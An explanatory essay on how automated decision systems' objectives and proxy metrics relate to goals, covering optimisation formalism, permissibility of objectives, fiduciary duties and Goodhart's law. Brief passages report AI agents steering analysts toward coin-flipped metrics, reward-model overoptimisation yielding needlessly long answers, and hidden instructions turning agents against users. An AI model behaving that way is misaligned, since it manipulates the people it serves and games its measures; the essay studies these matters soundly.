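# What automated decision systems may be optimised for, and how well their metrics stand for the goal

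## What does it mean to optimise for something?

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes or recommends choices in large numbers, such as which post comes next in a feed, what a flight costs today, which applicants get an interview, or how a chatbot words its answer. Its builders tune it towards a measured quantity, such as minutes watched or loans repaid, which usually stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Whether the system's owners may pursue that goal at all is a separate question from whether the quantity represents it. A bad outcome can come from either the goal or the measure, and the remedies differ.

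To optimise, in the mathematical sense, is to search a set of options for the one that scores best. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes any such problem by three components. The decision variable, $x$, is whatever the decision-maker can set. The objective, $f(x)$, is the quantity to raise or lower. The constraints are limits that $x$ must respect even when breaking them would improve the objective, and the options that respect them form the feasible set $F$. The problem is to choose $x$ in $F$ so that $f(x)$ is as large (or as small) as possible. When fitting a straight line to data, for example, the decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, the objective is the sum of squared gaps between line and data, and there are no constraints. Training a large neural network is the same kind of search with far more variables.

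A value can be either an objective or a constraint, and the choice matters a good deal. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private firms might maximise profit, subject to a contract that requires some service in poor neighbourhoods. A public agency might maximise access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but the firms have no reason to run more buses than the contract requires, because a constraint only rules out options that violate it and does not rank the rest.

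The objective is also a single number, while institutions nearly always want several things. Someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls that task political as well as technical.

### From goal to behaviour

Several steps separate what an organisation wants from what its system does. The intended goal is the state of affairs that the people responsible want to bring about. They express it through a concept, such as creditworthiness. They then pick a metric, a measured number, to represent the concept; if nobody can measure the concept directly, the metric is a proxy. For a predictive model, the metric supplies the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that predicts "creditworthiness"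 by predicting the probability of a missed payment. Engineers then write an objective in terms of the metric, and the system's behaviour results from the search for a good score.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one such chain formed. One of the two researchers spent six months in a corporate data science team. The team's projects included work for "CarCorp" (a pseudonym), which sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or short credit histories. CarCorp calls these people leads.

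| Link | At CarCorp | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Keep dealers as paying customers | Executives and project managers |
| Concept | "Lead quality", read as the chance that a given dealer will finance this person's car | Managers and business analysts |
| Metric | Dealers' past decisions; later, a credit score above 500 | Business analysts and data scientists, within the data at hand |
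| Objective | Sort leads into above and below 500 with few errors | Data scientists |
| Behaviour | Leads below 500 might never reach a dealer | Nobody directly; it follows from the other links and the data |

The metric changed because few dealers shared their decisions with the company. About a tenth of the leads came with a credit score, given only as a range, and market analysis and word of mouth suggested that 500 was the score that mattered. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and the models classified these little better than chance. The company halted the project. By then the business analyst was explaining the failure as a difficulty in classifying credit scores, and no longer mentioned lead quality, which the project was meant to improve.

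The switch would have mattered to borrowers. The earlier formulation sends each lead to the dealer most likely to lend, whereas the threshold excludes people who score below 500, even if some dealer has financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not declare either version fairer, because matching on past decisions repeats whatever biases dealers already have, while the threshold might send them unfamiliar applicants. The team never debated the choice in terms of fairness.

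Practical convenience seems to weigh heavily in the choice of metric elsewhere too. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees often tolerated a doubtful match between target variable and concept but insisted on predictive accuracy. One refused to proceed below 0.7 on a standard accuracy score, where 0.5 is chance. Another, modelling complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney function. That project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic. Fifteen interviews and one company cannot establish how common this is, but they do give a reason to expect it, since accuracy comes as a single number, unlike the match between a variable and a concept.

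Higher up, managers do the translation. Chris Wiggins, in a 2018 column for Columbia University's Data Science Institute, describes how companies set goals such as revenue and product managers relate them to indicators such as time spent in an app. Models need not be trained on these indicators. The University of Toronto teaching module *Recommender System Objectives* gives the example of engagement, a business term for how often or how deeply people use a product. As far as its instructors know, companies use engagement to judge changes to a system, and the learning algorithm does not maximise it directly. But if staff keep every change that raises engagement and discard the rest, the company is still optimising for engagement, with its staff doing part of the search.

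Training a model on an objective that reflects the designer's priorities may not produce the behaviour the designer wants. For example, an engineer training a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays might penalise missed cases more heavily than false alarms, because missed cases are worse. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows that this can produce a worse model by the engineer's own standard. The weighting gives the right incentive for choosing a label, given what the model has learned, but it can weaken the incentive to learn from the images in the first place.

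### When an AI agent picks the metric

AI agents now do some of this translation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a 2026 study of its programming agent Claude Code that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Choosing a metric looks like part of deciding how to build a system, but it also settles much of what gets built.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests how well language models handle a mismatch between the quantity a decision needs and the one the records contain. One of its settings is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide whether to investigate a report. They need to know the risk to a child if nobody intervenes, $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, which is the expected outcome $Y$ without intervention, given what is known about the case, $X$. The records instead reflect $E[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under whatever staff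 actually did. If services helped a family, the records make that family look low-risk, and a model trained on them may recommend leaving similar families alone. Under certain assumptions, a simple repair is to train only on cases where nobody intervened.

Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models in the first round produced code that dealt with this in the child-welfare or healthcare settings, and five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, success reached 99–100%. The models could therefore write the right code, but mostly did not choose the right target unprompted. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, so rates in real agencies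 may differ.

A human expert may not catch the error either. In an experiment at Anthropic, 50 analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative with an agent's help. One of their choices was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that a coin flip settled which option each agent would argue for. Zhang and Coston report that 92% of analysts chose the outcome measure their agent preferred. Analysts who had already stated a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and both options were reasonable, so these figures overstate what an ordinary session would produce.

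### Six ways to go wrong

Laufer and colleagues divide optimisation into four stages: modelling (choosing the variables, objective and constraints), measurement (tying the variables to data), computing (finding a solution) and application (acting on it). They identify six problems that people tend to neglect. The first three on this list arise in modelling, and one arises in each later stage.

1. Misspecified values. A shirt company that minimises the cost of cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because nothing in its objective or constraints registers them.
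2. Badly drawn decision boundaries. A transport authority sets road tolls and carpool lanes as two separate problems, although tolls change the number of cars on the road and so the value of the lanes.
3. Neglect of other people's interests and decisions. A board of directors with no union representative may put investors first and pay out earnings as dividends. With a representative, it might spend more on wages.
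4. Mislabelling and mismeasurement. Investment software that picks assets by estimated return tends to overbuy the ones with the largest estimation errors, since an overestimate looks like a bargain.
5. Faulty solution steps. Exact answers can take too long to compute, so programs often settle for approximate ones. A method that guarantees a delivery route no more than twice the shortest length may return one that is nearly twice as long, and a firm that calls this route "optimal" misleads its customers.
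6. "Optimal" as a justification. Replace "maximise" with "minimise" and the worst option becomes the optimal one. In fact any decision at all is optimal for some problem: shrink the feasible set until nothing else is left in it.

### Two videos

A system can serve its goal badly even when its data are accurate and its calculations are correct. Suppose a company wants its feed to show people videos they are glad to have seen. It has watch times for every viewing but ratings for very few, so its engineers rank videos by expected watch time. A viewer would watch video A for 6 minutes and later rate it +2, but would watch video B for 9 minutes and rate it −1. If the feed has one free slot, the system shows her B, although A would serve the company's goal better.

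No step malfunctioned here. The forecast was right, the sorting was right, and the viewer got the video she regrets. The numbers are invented, but the objective is not far-fetched. "Watch time was the priority", the former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot told the *Guardian* about YouTube's recommendations, in a remark that Wiggins quotes. (It is one ex-employee's account, from 2018 at the latest.)

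To rank A first, the engineers could add the rating to the score with some weight $w$, so that A scores $6 + 2w$ and B scores $9 - w$. A wins when $w$ is greater than 1, which means counting one rating point as worth more than one minute of viewing. Somebody has to choose that weight, because it can't be calculated from the viewing records. Alternatively, the engineers could add a constraint that bars any video with an expected rating below zero, which would remove B. But a video C, watched for 8 minutes and rated 0, would pass the constraint and beat A, because the permitted videos are still ranked by minutes watched.

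### A better metric for a worse goal

Ranking by later ratings would improve this feed, but only because the feed's goal was acceptable to begin with. If the goal were plainly unacceptable, a metric that matched it more closely would not be an improvement.

| | Faithful metric | Unfaithful metric |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible goal: show people videos they will be glad to have seen | Rank by later rating; A fills the slot | Rank by minutes watched; B fills the slot |
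| Impermissible goal: sell needless repairs to people too confused to refuse | Rank households by predicted chance of paying twice for the same repair; salespeople reach the most vulnerable | Rank households by the owner's age; salespeople reach many people who hang up |

Replacing the unfaithful metric with the faithful one helps viewers in the top row but produces more victims in the bottom row. A more faithful metric brings the system closer to its goal. Whether that is good depends on whether the people affected gain or lose as a result, which the metric doesn't measure. The bottom-right case is still harmful because some of the older owners will pay, though the metric's inaccuracy limits the damage.

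Real goals are seldom so plainly bad. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how much of a discount would sway each applicant. If tuition is \$20,000 a year, one full scholarship could pay for a student who cannot afford any of it. The same money, split into four discounts of \$5,000, may attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining \$15,000, bringing in \$240,000 over four years. Passi and Barocas report that such strategies have moved support towards wealthier applicants and away from equally qualified poorer ones. A more accurate model of how applicants respond to price would move that support more efficiently. A university might reply that the extra revenue pays for teaching, or for other students' aid. That may be true, but it is a defence of the goal, which needs a moral justification that a better price model cannot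 provide.

Saying that "the algorithm decided" to refuse a loan or take away a scholarship describes only the last step, the search for the best score, and leaves out the people who chose what would count as a good score. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that people make these systems, and that their technical choices promote characteristics they think valuable. Technical research can also hide these choices. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that much of the discussion takes as given the goal, the people subject to the decision and the options open to the decision-maker.

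At CarCorp, however, no one person chose the credit-score threshold as the company's objective. It emerged from missing data, a rule of thumb and several people's attempts to keep a project alive. In Anthropic's experiment, a persuasive agent won acceptance for a metric chosen by coin flip. "A human chose this" can therefore mean only that several people let it stand. Because they could have done otherwise, they are still responsible for defending the objective. How much they are to blame is harder to say, and can't be determined from the mathematics. Laufer and colleagues point out that the shirt company's formula looks the same whether its designers had never heard about the factory's working conditions or had read the inspection report and left them out.

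## What makes an objective permissible or impermissible?

A critic can fault the choice of an objective on five grounds:

1. The end itself is wrong. A firm wants to sell needless repairs to confused homeowners.
2. The end is acceptable, but the most effective means to it are wrong. A charity wants donations, and invented stories about sick children bring in the most money.
3. The foreseeable effects are too harmful. A delivery firm minimises delivery times, knowing that its riders will jump red lights.
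4. Pursuing it betrays a duty to the person affected. A financial adviser's software ranks pension funds by the commission they pay her.
5. The people who chose it lacked the authority or the consent to do so. An analyst at a bus agency replaces the elected council's aim, a service in every district, with total passenger numbers.

Moral theories disagree about whether deceit, disloyalty and missing consent are wrong in themselves. Consequentialists judge a choice by its results alone, so for them these are wrong only insofar as they make things go worse. On rights-based views, there are things nobody may do to a person even if the overall result would be better. On role-based views, people's duties depend on the position they hold, so a doctor owes her patient things that a shopkeeper doesn't owe a customer.

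A tutoring app might tell pupils they rank lower in their class than they do, because worried pupils study more and pass more exams. A consequentialist might approve after weighing the extra passes against the worry and the loss of trust if the pupils found out. A defender of rights would object to the lie itself. On a role-based view, the lie is worse from a tutor than from a classmate, because pupils rely on a tutor to tell them how they are doing.

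### Wrong ends

The case for looking at the end first is familiar from the repair firm: a better model only finds it more victims.

It is difficult to judge an objective by its end, because the end exists in people's heads and the harm comes from what the system does. A bank's fraud team could use the repair firm's list of easily confused homeowners to protect them. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think intentions don't settle whether an act is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, on their view, a bad intention shows what was wrong with someone's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

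That may be correct for single acts, but an objective is a standing rule for choosing among acts that nobody has thought of yet. The bank and the repair firm might have the same list today, but next month the firm will keep whichever changes sell more needless repairs. The owners' purpose therefore still matters, if only as the best guide to what they will do with the system next.

### Wrong means: goals and side constraints

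Optimising for an objective favours whatever scores best, including means that nobody would have approved in advance. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as goals, which a person tries to promote, and as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal.

Suppose a messaging company can stop a gang from reading three customers' private messages, but only by secretly reading the messages of a fourth customer, who has done nothing wrong. For each action $x$ the company could take, let $v(x)$ be the total number of privacy violations and $u(x)$ the number the company itself commits. Reading the fourth customer's messages gives $v = 1$ and $u = 1$, and holding back gives $v = 3$ and $u = 0$. If privacy is a goal, the company should minimise $v$, so it reads the messages. Nozick, quoted in a University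 at Buffalo course module, called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights". If privacy is a side constraint, the company may choose only among actions with $u = 0$, so it holds back.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's argument for side constraints begins from the fact that people lead separate lives. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to spare herself more later. If she suffers the pain and someone else benefits, there is no larger person for whom the exchange was worth it. This bears on any system that maximises an average, because small gains to many users can then offset a grave loss to one.

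A utilitarian can reply that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that the dentist example is just one case of this. The same encyclopedia article finds Nozick's material suggestive but not compelling, and says he never explains why rights should prevail in every case except, perhaps, when catastrophe threatens. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separateness could make sacrificing them hard to justify without making it unjustifiable.

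Side constraints are attractive in practice because a person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by refraining from the forbidden acts, while goals often conflict. A Pomona College course page discusses a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another. On Nozick's view he faces no dilemma, since he may not kill and nothing requires him to save the others that way. Consent can also lift a constraint. For example, a boxer who agrees to a match permits his opponent to hit him.

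### Can constraints make a bad objective acceptable?

Constraints work best when the end is acceptable. The charity can forbid invented stories and still raise money for a good cause.

The same remedy does little for the repair firm. If the firm forbids false statements, its system will search for true but misleading ones, such as "houses of this age often have roof problems". If the firm also requires every owner to understand that the repair is needless and agree to it anyway, hardly anyone will buy. These constraints protect people only by making it almost impossible to sell needless repairs, and the firm would do better to give up that goal.

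Even when the goal is acceptable, constraints are weaker than they look. A system tends to meet only the required minimum, as with the private bus firms and their contracts. Laufer and colleagues add that some constraints are trivial, meaning that the system would have chosen the same option without them. Kloumann and Tygert (2020, *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*) argue that setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising when people disagree or know little, unless too many people push at the boundaries. That advantage may not hold when the boundaries are set for an optimiser, because it pushes at every boundary that keeps it from a better score.

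Risk is a further problem for side constraints. A rule against ever harming a user would prohibit almost any large service, because something will go wrong for somebody among a hundred million users. Builders therefore set a threshold, such as no more than 10 reports of lost sleep per 1,000 users. Choosing 10 over 5 means weighing users' sleep against something else, and side constraints were meant to exclude that kind of trade-off.

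### Foreseen harm and double effect

Foreseeable harm counts against an objective whatever its purpose, because good intentions do not help the people it hurts. Companies whose business is predicting behaviour also have less excuse for failing to predict the harm. But banning all foreseeable harm would rule out nearly every objective. The makers of a navigation app, for example, know that some drivers will crash while following its directions. Permissibility therefore has to depend on whether the harm is too great for the good that comes with it, and people weigh the two differently.

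The doctrine of double effect adds a test that does not depend on weighing alone. Its usual source is Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and the standard illustration is a pair of bombers. One aims at civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the other aims at a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. According to the doctrine, the bomber who aims at civilians acts wrongly, but the other may act permissibly. In the version that Joseph Mangan gave in 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if four conditions all hold:

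- the act itself is good, or at least indifferent;
- the person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a sufficiently serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee that their actions will cause harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

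Two video services might have equally many compulsive users, meaning people who keep watching although they have tried to stop. The owners of one maximise time spent, expecting that some viewers will become compulsive, while the owners of the other set out to make viewers compulsive. If the results are the same, a consequentialist will judge that both objectives are permissible or neither is. Under double effect, the owners who aim at compulsion act wrongly, while those who aim at time spent may have a defence if their service does enough good and they try to limit the harm.

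A problem with the defence is that the harm may be a means to the objective. Suppose the service that maximises time spent has 1,000 viewers, of whom 980 watch for 30 minutes a day and 20 watch compulsively for 300 minutes. The total is 35,400 minutes. If the 20 recovered and watched for 30 minutes, the total would fall to 30,000. The bomber who aims at a military target loses nothing if the civilians survive, whereas these owners would lose about 15% of the quantity they are maximising. Compulsive viewing is therefore one of the means by which they get their result. If the owners really want viewers to enjoy themselves, the extra minutes contribute little or nothing to that goal, and the owners should be glad to lose them.

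Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether a person intended them. Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something because their involvement served his purpose, and whether it harmed them. If so, the agency is direct and needs a stronger justification, even if the harm itself was of no use to him. Compulsive viewers fit this description, since the company wants them to watch and the watching harms them, but people living near its noisy data centre do not, because the company has no use for their presence.

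However, Quinn's test is broad enough to cover a ski resort, which draws people into an activity for its own profit even though some of them break their legs. The resort can answer that skiers know the risk and can go home when they like, but the video service can't say that of people who have tried to stop.

### When a system learns that compulsion works

Often nobody sets out to make use compulsive. Suppose engineers build a system to maximise time spent and let it schedule notifications. After some weeks, it is sending many of them at 1 a.m. to people who recently deleted and reinstalled the app. The doctrine of double effect concerns what agents intend, and philosophers dispute whether software can intend anything. At this stage the owners don't know what is happening, though they may be at fault for not checking.

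Then an analyst reports that the notifications add 5 minutes a day to the average user's viewing, and that 4 of those minutes come from compulsive use. A schedule with no messages after 10 p.m. would add 1 minute and cause almost no compulsive use. The owners keep the 1 a.m. messages. Their only gain over the other schedule is the 4 minutes of compulsive use, so they have now chosen compulsion as a means to time spent, even if they never wished for compulsive viewers. They differ from owners who planned it mainly in how they came to it.

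The distinction between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it still applies if the owners have another reason for sending the late messages. Perhaps night-shift workers find them useful, and the owners have already switched them off for everyone who shows signs of wanting to quit. Refusing to commission the analyst's report would not give the owners the same defence, because they can't reduce a harm they have deliberately avoided measuring.

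Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A critic who already dislikes the notifications may therefore be too quick to conclude that their effects were intended. Comparing the two schedules reduces this risk because it relies on what the owners rejected rather than on anyone's opinion of their character.

### Duties to the person affected

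A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, exercises judgement on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. The law already imposes this duty on human agents, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes as a shift from serving oneself to serving the other. The best argument for treating disloyalty as a separate ground for impermissibility is that it can occur without harm. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that conflict. Similarly, an adviser whose software ranks funds by commission wrongs her client even when the fund that pays her most is also the best one for him.

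In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies which collect people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Lange makes a narrower case for treating the developers of AI assistants that people use over long periods as fiduciaries. These developers have discretion over matters central to users' welfare, and users come to rely on them without being able to check how they use that discretion. This alone doesn't make them fiduciaries, since employers also have discretion over their staff's interests without being fiduciaries. The developers must also undertake to act for the user. Lange argues that they do so through design, when they build an assistant that appears attentive and concerned and invites people to depend on it.

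Lange separates three kinds of metric. Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the developer knows of a flaw and leaves it because fixing it would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest outright. The developer must eliminate this conflict or, if that is impossible, neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training and by bringing in independent reviewers. If neither works, the developer must stop the activity.

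Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, is somewhat more permissive, and would let a conversational agent pursue engagement as long as the user's interests came first. Erickson also thinks disclosure would deal with many conflicts, while Lange considers it inadequate where the conflict is built into the assistant's development. Secret conflicts are the easiest to condemn. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company can give an agent hidden instructions that work against the user it is supposed to serve.

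The most serious objection is that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* reports Khan and Pozen's argument that, under Delaware law, Facebook, Google and Twitter would have to limit their duties to users because their duty to shareholders is higher. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) also doubt that Balkin's proposal can resolve its own tensions, and fear that it would encourage complacency about the power of large platforms. Lange replies that his account is narrower, and that it supplements regulation and competition policy without replacing them.

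The company's undertaking is also open to doubt, because its terms of service may disclaim it. Lange holds that fiduciary law can recognise an undertaking all the same, but he acknowledges a rival view that fiduciary duties are only default terms of a contract. If that view is right, clear terms could presumably narrow those duties. Lange's argument is against assistants whose optimisation is shaped by retention or revenue metrics, and how many assistants fit that description is a factual question it can't settle.

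### Authority and consent

A sensible objective may still be someone else's to choose. The bus analyst may be right that total passenger numbers are a better aim than a service in every district, but the voters elected the council to decide that. Laufer and colleagues note that writing down a decision variable assumes that somebody controls it, but does not address whether they should. Models for "workforce optimisation", for instance, may assume that managers can allocate employees' time freely. The people affected by a decision may not even know that anyone made one, like those living downstream of a polluting factory.

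Authority also explains some resistance to automated decision systems that looks irrational from outside. Laufer and colleagues cite a paper on why financial firms were slow to adopt software that chooses investments. According to that paper, perhaps the most important reason was political, because the firms would have had to reorganise and managers did not want to hand their decisions to quantitative analysts.

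Requiring everyone's consent would block almost all public decisions, because every bus timetable leaves somebody worse off. Consent given by clicking "I agree" is easy to obtain and shows little. Authority does not make an objective right either, since a council can follow the proper procedure and still vote for a cruel policy. A lack of authority is a reason to return the choice to the people entitled to make it, whatever its merits. It is often unclear who those people are, and Laufer and colleagues leave open which norms make an optimisation legitimate.

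### Is a single number the problem?

Some critics object to reducing an objective to one number. Kloumann and Tygert argue that some people take fairness to mean the same rules for everyone while others take it to mean similar results, and that the two generally can't be reconciled. They add that a doctor reads many test results rather than reducing a patient to a single health score, and may tolerate a poor figure for blood fats while dealing with blood pressure.

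Preferences may also fail to fit any scale. Someone who compares universities on several criteria might prefer Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale and Yale to Princeton, because a different majority of the criteria decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, since Princeton's score would have to be higher than itself.

Kloumann and Tygert's most technical argument comes from statistics. When someone estimates three or more unrelated averages, the James–Stein method lowers the expected total error by making each estimate depend on the others. They find this dependence bizarre. Although the expected total error falls, the estimate of a particular average can get worse. This resembles Nozick's complaint about adding up gains and losses across separate people.

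Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit exists for comparing them. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. For example, a town may be unable to rank a new library against a new park. If it thought them exactly equal, ten extra books should make it prefer the library, but they usually don't.

Defenders of explicit objectives reply that refusing to state weights only hides them. As Laufer and colleagues note, an optimised decision reflects some balance of values whether or not its designer thought about it. Suppose a hospital turns down a \$2 million scheme that would have saved ten lives (\$200,000 per life) and later spends \$500,000 to save one. If nothing else was at stake, more people died because the hospital was reluctant to put a price on life. If it had stated its weights, somebody could have pointed out the inconsistency.

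The reply is correct about any system that ranks options by a score. A feed that combines minutes with ratings uses a weight, even if an engineer picked it without much thought. The reply is less convincing about people, because a committee that decides case by case may have no stable weights to hide, as the university example suggests.

Sometimes no set of weights can express what people want. Suppose three bus plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for service to the north and south of a city. However the planners weight the two halves, one of the lopsided plans gets the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, each lopsided plan scores 5 and the balanced plan scores 4. Planners who want the balanced plan could instead rank plans by the service to the worse-served half. That score is also a single number, so the problem here is the weighted sum.

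Kloumann and Tygert would rather imitate the courts, prohibiting what proves harmful and leaving hard cases to judges. They accept that one number may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. For more consequential systems, it seems sensible to base decisions on more than a score and to write down the score's weights, which may still be wrong but which people can then dispute.

### Maximising completed loan applications

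An online lender tells its system to maximise completed loan applications. The system tests two pages on 1,000 visitors each. The plain page shows the total cost before the form. The other shows only the weekly payment, next to a countdown clock. For simplicity, assume that the lender accepts everyone who applies. (The figures are invented.)

| | Plain page | Countdown page |
|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 200 | 300 |
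| Borrowers who repay without difficulty | 180 | 230 |
| Borrowers who cannot keep up | 20 | 70 |

The system picks the countdown page.

Helping people apply for loans they want is reasonable, but a lender wants completed applications for a further purpose. If it hopes borrowers will fall behind so that it can charge late fees, its goal is wrong. If it wants its money back, the 50 extra borrowers in difficulty are bad for the lender too, and the problem is the metric.

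The means are easier to judge. The countdown page does better partly because it hides the total cost, which a defender of rights would reject even if every borrower repaid. Because lending is an acceptable end, a constraint can help, such as requiring every page to show the total cost before the form. But the countdown clock would remain, and the system would keep searching for other ways to pressure borrowers.

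Compared with the plain page, the countdown page adds 50 borrowers who repay and 50 who cannot. If a successful loan is worth \$300 to the borrower and a failed one costs \$1,000, borrowers lose \$35,000 overall. A consequentialist would also count the lender's profits and the effects on the borrowers' families. The result is less clear under double effect. The lender uses the borrower's ignorance of the cost as its means, and the later hardship could count as a side effect unless the lender also profits from it. Under Quinn's test, the lender's agency is direct either way, because it draws people into borrowing for its own purposes and the borrowing harms them.

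Whether the lender betrays a duty depends on who runs the page. Most people who visit a lender's own site know that it wants to lend, but they have less reason to expect this of a chatbot that offers to find "the right loan for you". In one of Erickson's examples, someone asks a platform for advice on small-business loans, and the platform would have to disclose that it has taken money from payday lenders. Suppose instead that an assistant has advised someone for months, and its developer tunes it to increase completed applications because each one earns a fee. On Lange's account, the developer is in breach even if every loan turns out to be suitable.

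The remaining question is whether the people who chose the metric had the authority to do so. They were probably a marketing team, which is normal, and customers don't expect a vote on a shop's sales targets. But the countdown page brings in many more borrowers who cannot repay, so the team has in effect changed the lender's policy on credit risk, which more senior people usually decide. The borrowers did agree to their loans, but the lender should not treat that as consent to the total cost from those who never saw it.

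The lender could meet most of these objections by showing the full cost, removing the clock and counting only applications from people who can afford the loan. It would then be close to maximising the number of affordable loans it makes, and could state that as its objective.

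## Why does a metric come apart from the goal it stands for?

A lender that decides to maximise affordable loans needs a way to measure affordability. Suppose it counts a loan as affordable whenever the income on the application form covers the repayments. This check may have worked well for years, but a system tuned to maximise the count will favour whichever page wording leads people to report a higher income. The count then goes up, and more borrowers struggle to repay.

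People usually call this divergence between metric and goal Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly claimed that the more officials base decisions on a social statistic, the more other people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that Campbell arguably made the point first.

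The management scholar Steven Kerr applied the idea to rewards at work in an article also published in 1975. In an updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding one thing while hoping for another can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

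The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because exam results still carry some information about pupils in schools that teach to the exam. How much information a metric loses depends on how it differs from the goal and on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for options that score well.

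### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

1. Regressional. The metric contains noise, so anyone who picks high scorers also picks lucky errors. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Some of the tall players it gets won't be able to shoot.
2. Extremal. The metric tracks the goal over the range that people have observed, and stops tracking it further out. Longer answers from a chatbot may be better among those that people have rated, but only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report language models that wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.
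3. Causal. Acting on the metric changes whatever connected it to the goal. An energy firm that builds hundreds of windmills where the wind readings are highest will slow the wind there.
4. Adversarial. Other people have goals of their own and respond to the metric. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

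The lender's form could suffer from two of these failures. If the page's wording raises the incomes people state but not their actual incomes, the failure is causal. If applicants learn what the lender checks and overstate their incomes to pass, it is adversarial. Prosecuting people who lie would help only with the adversarial failure.

### How much does noise cost?

Noise is the simplest of the four and the only one that is always present. Suppose a company is choosing from a very large number of videos. Let $G$ be how glad viewers would be to have seen a video, and let $E$ be the error in the company's measurement of $G$. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). The company sees only the metric, $M = G + E$.

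| Videos chosen | Average $G$ if the company could choose by $G$ | Average $G$ when it chooses by $M$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.5 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 1.0 |

The harder the company selects, the further it falls short of what a perfect metric would have achieved. For a video with score $m$, the expected value of $G$ is

$$m \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(E)},$$

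which here is $m/2$, because $G$ and $E$ vary equally. On average, half of any high score is luck. Among the top 0.1%, the average score is 4.76 and the average $G$ is 2.38.

The correlation between $G$ and $M$ also weakens among the top-scoring videos, much as Goodhart described. It is 0.71 across all the videos, 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.25 within the top 0.1%, even though nobody has gamed the metric. The top videos' scores lie close together, but videos with the same score differ in quality as much at the top as elsewhere, so the score explains little of the difference in quality among them.

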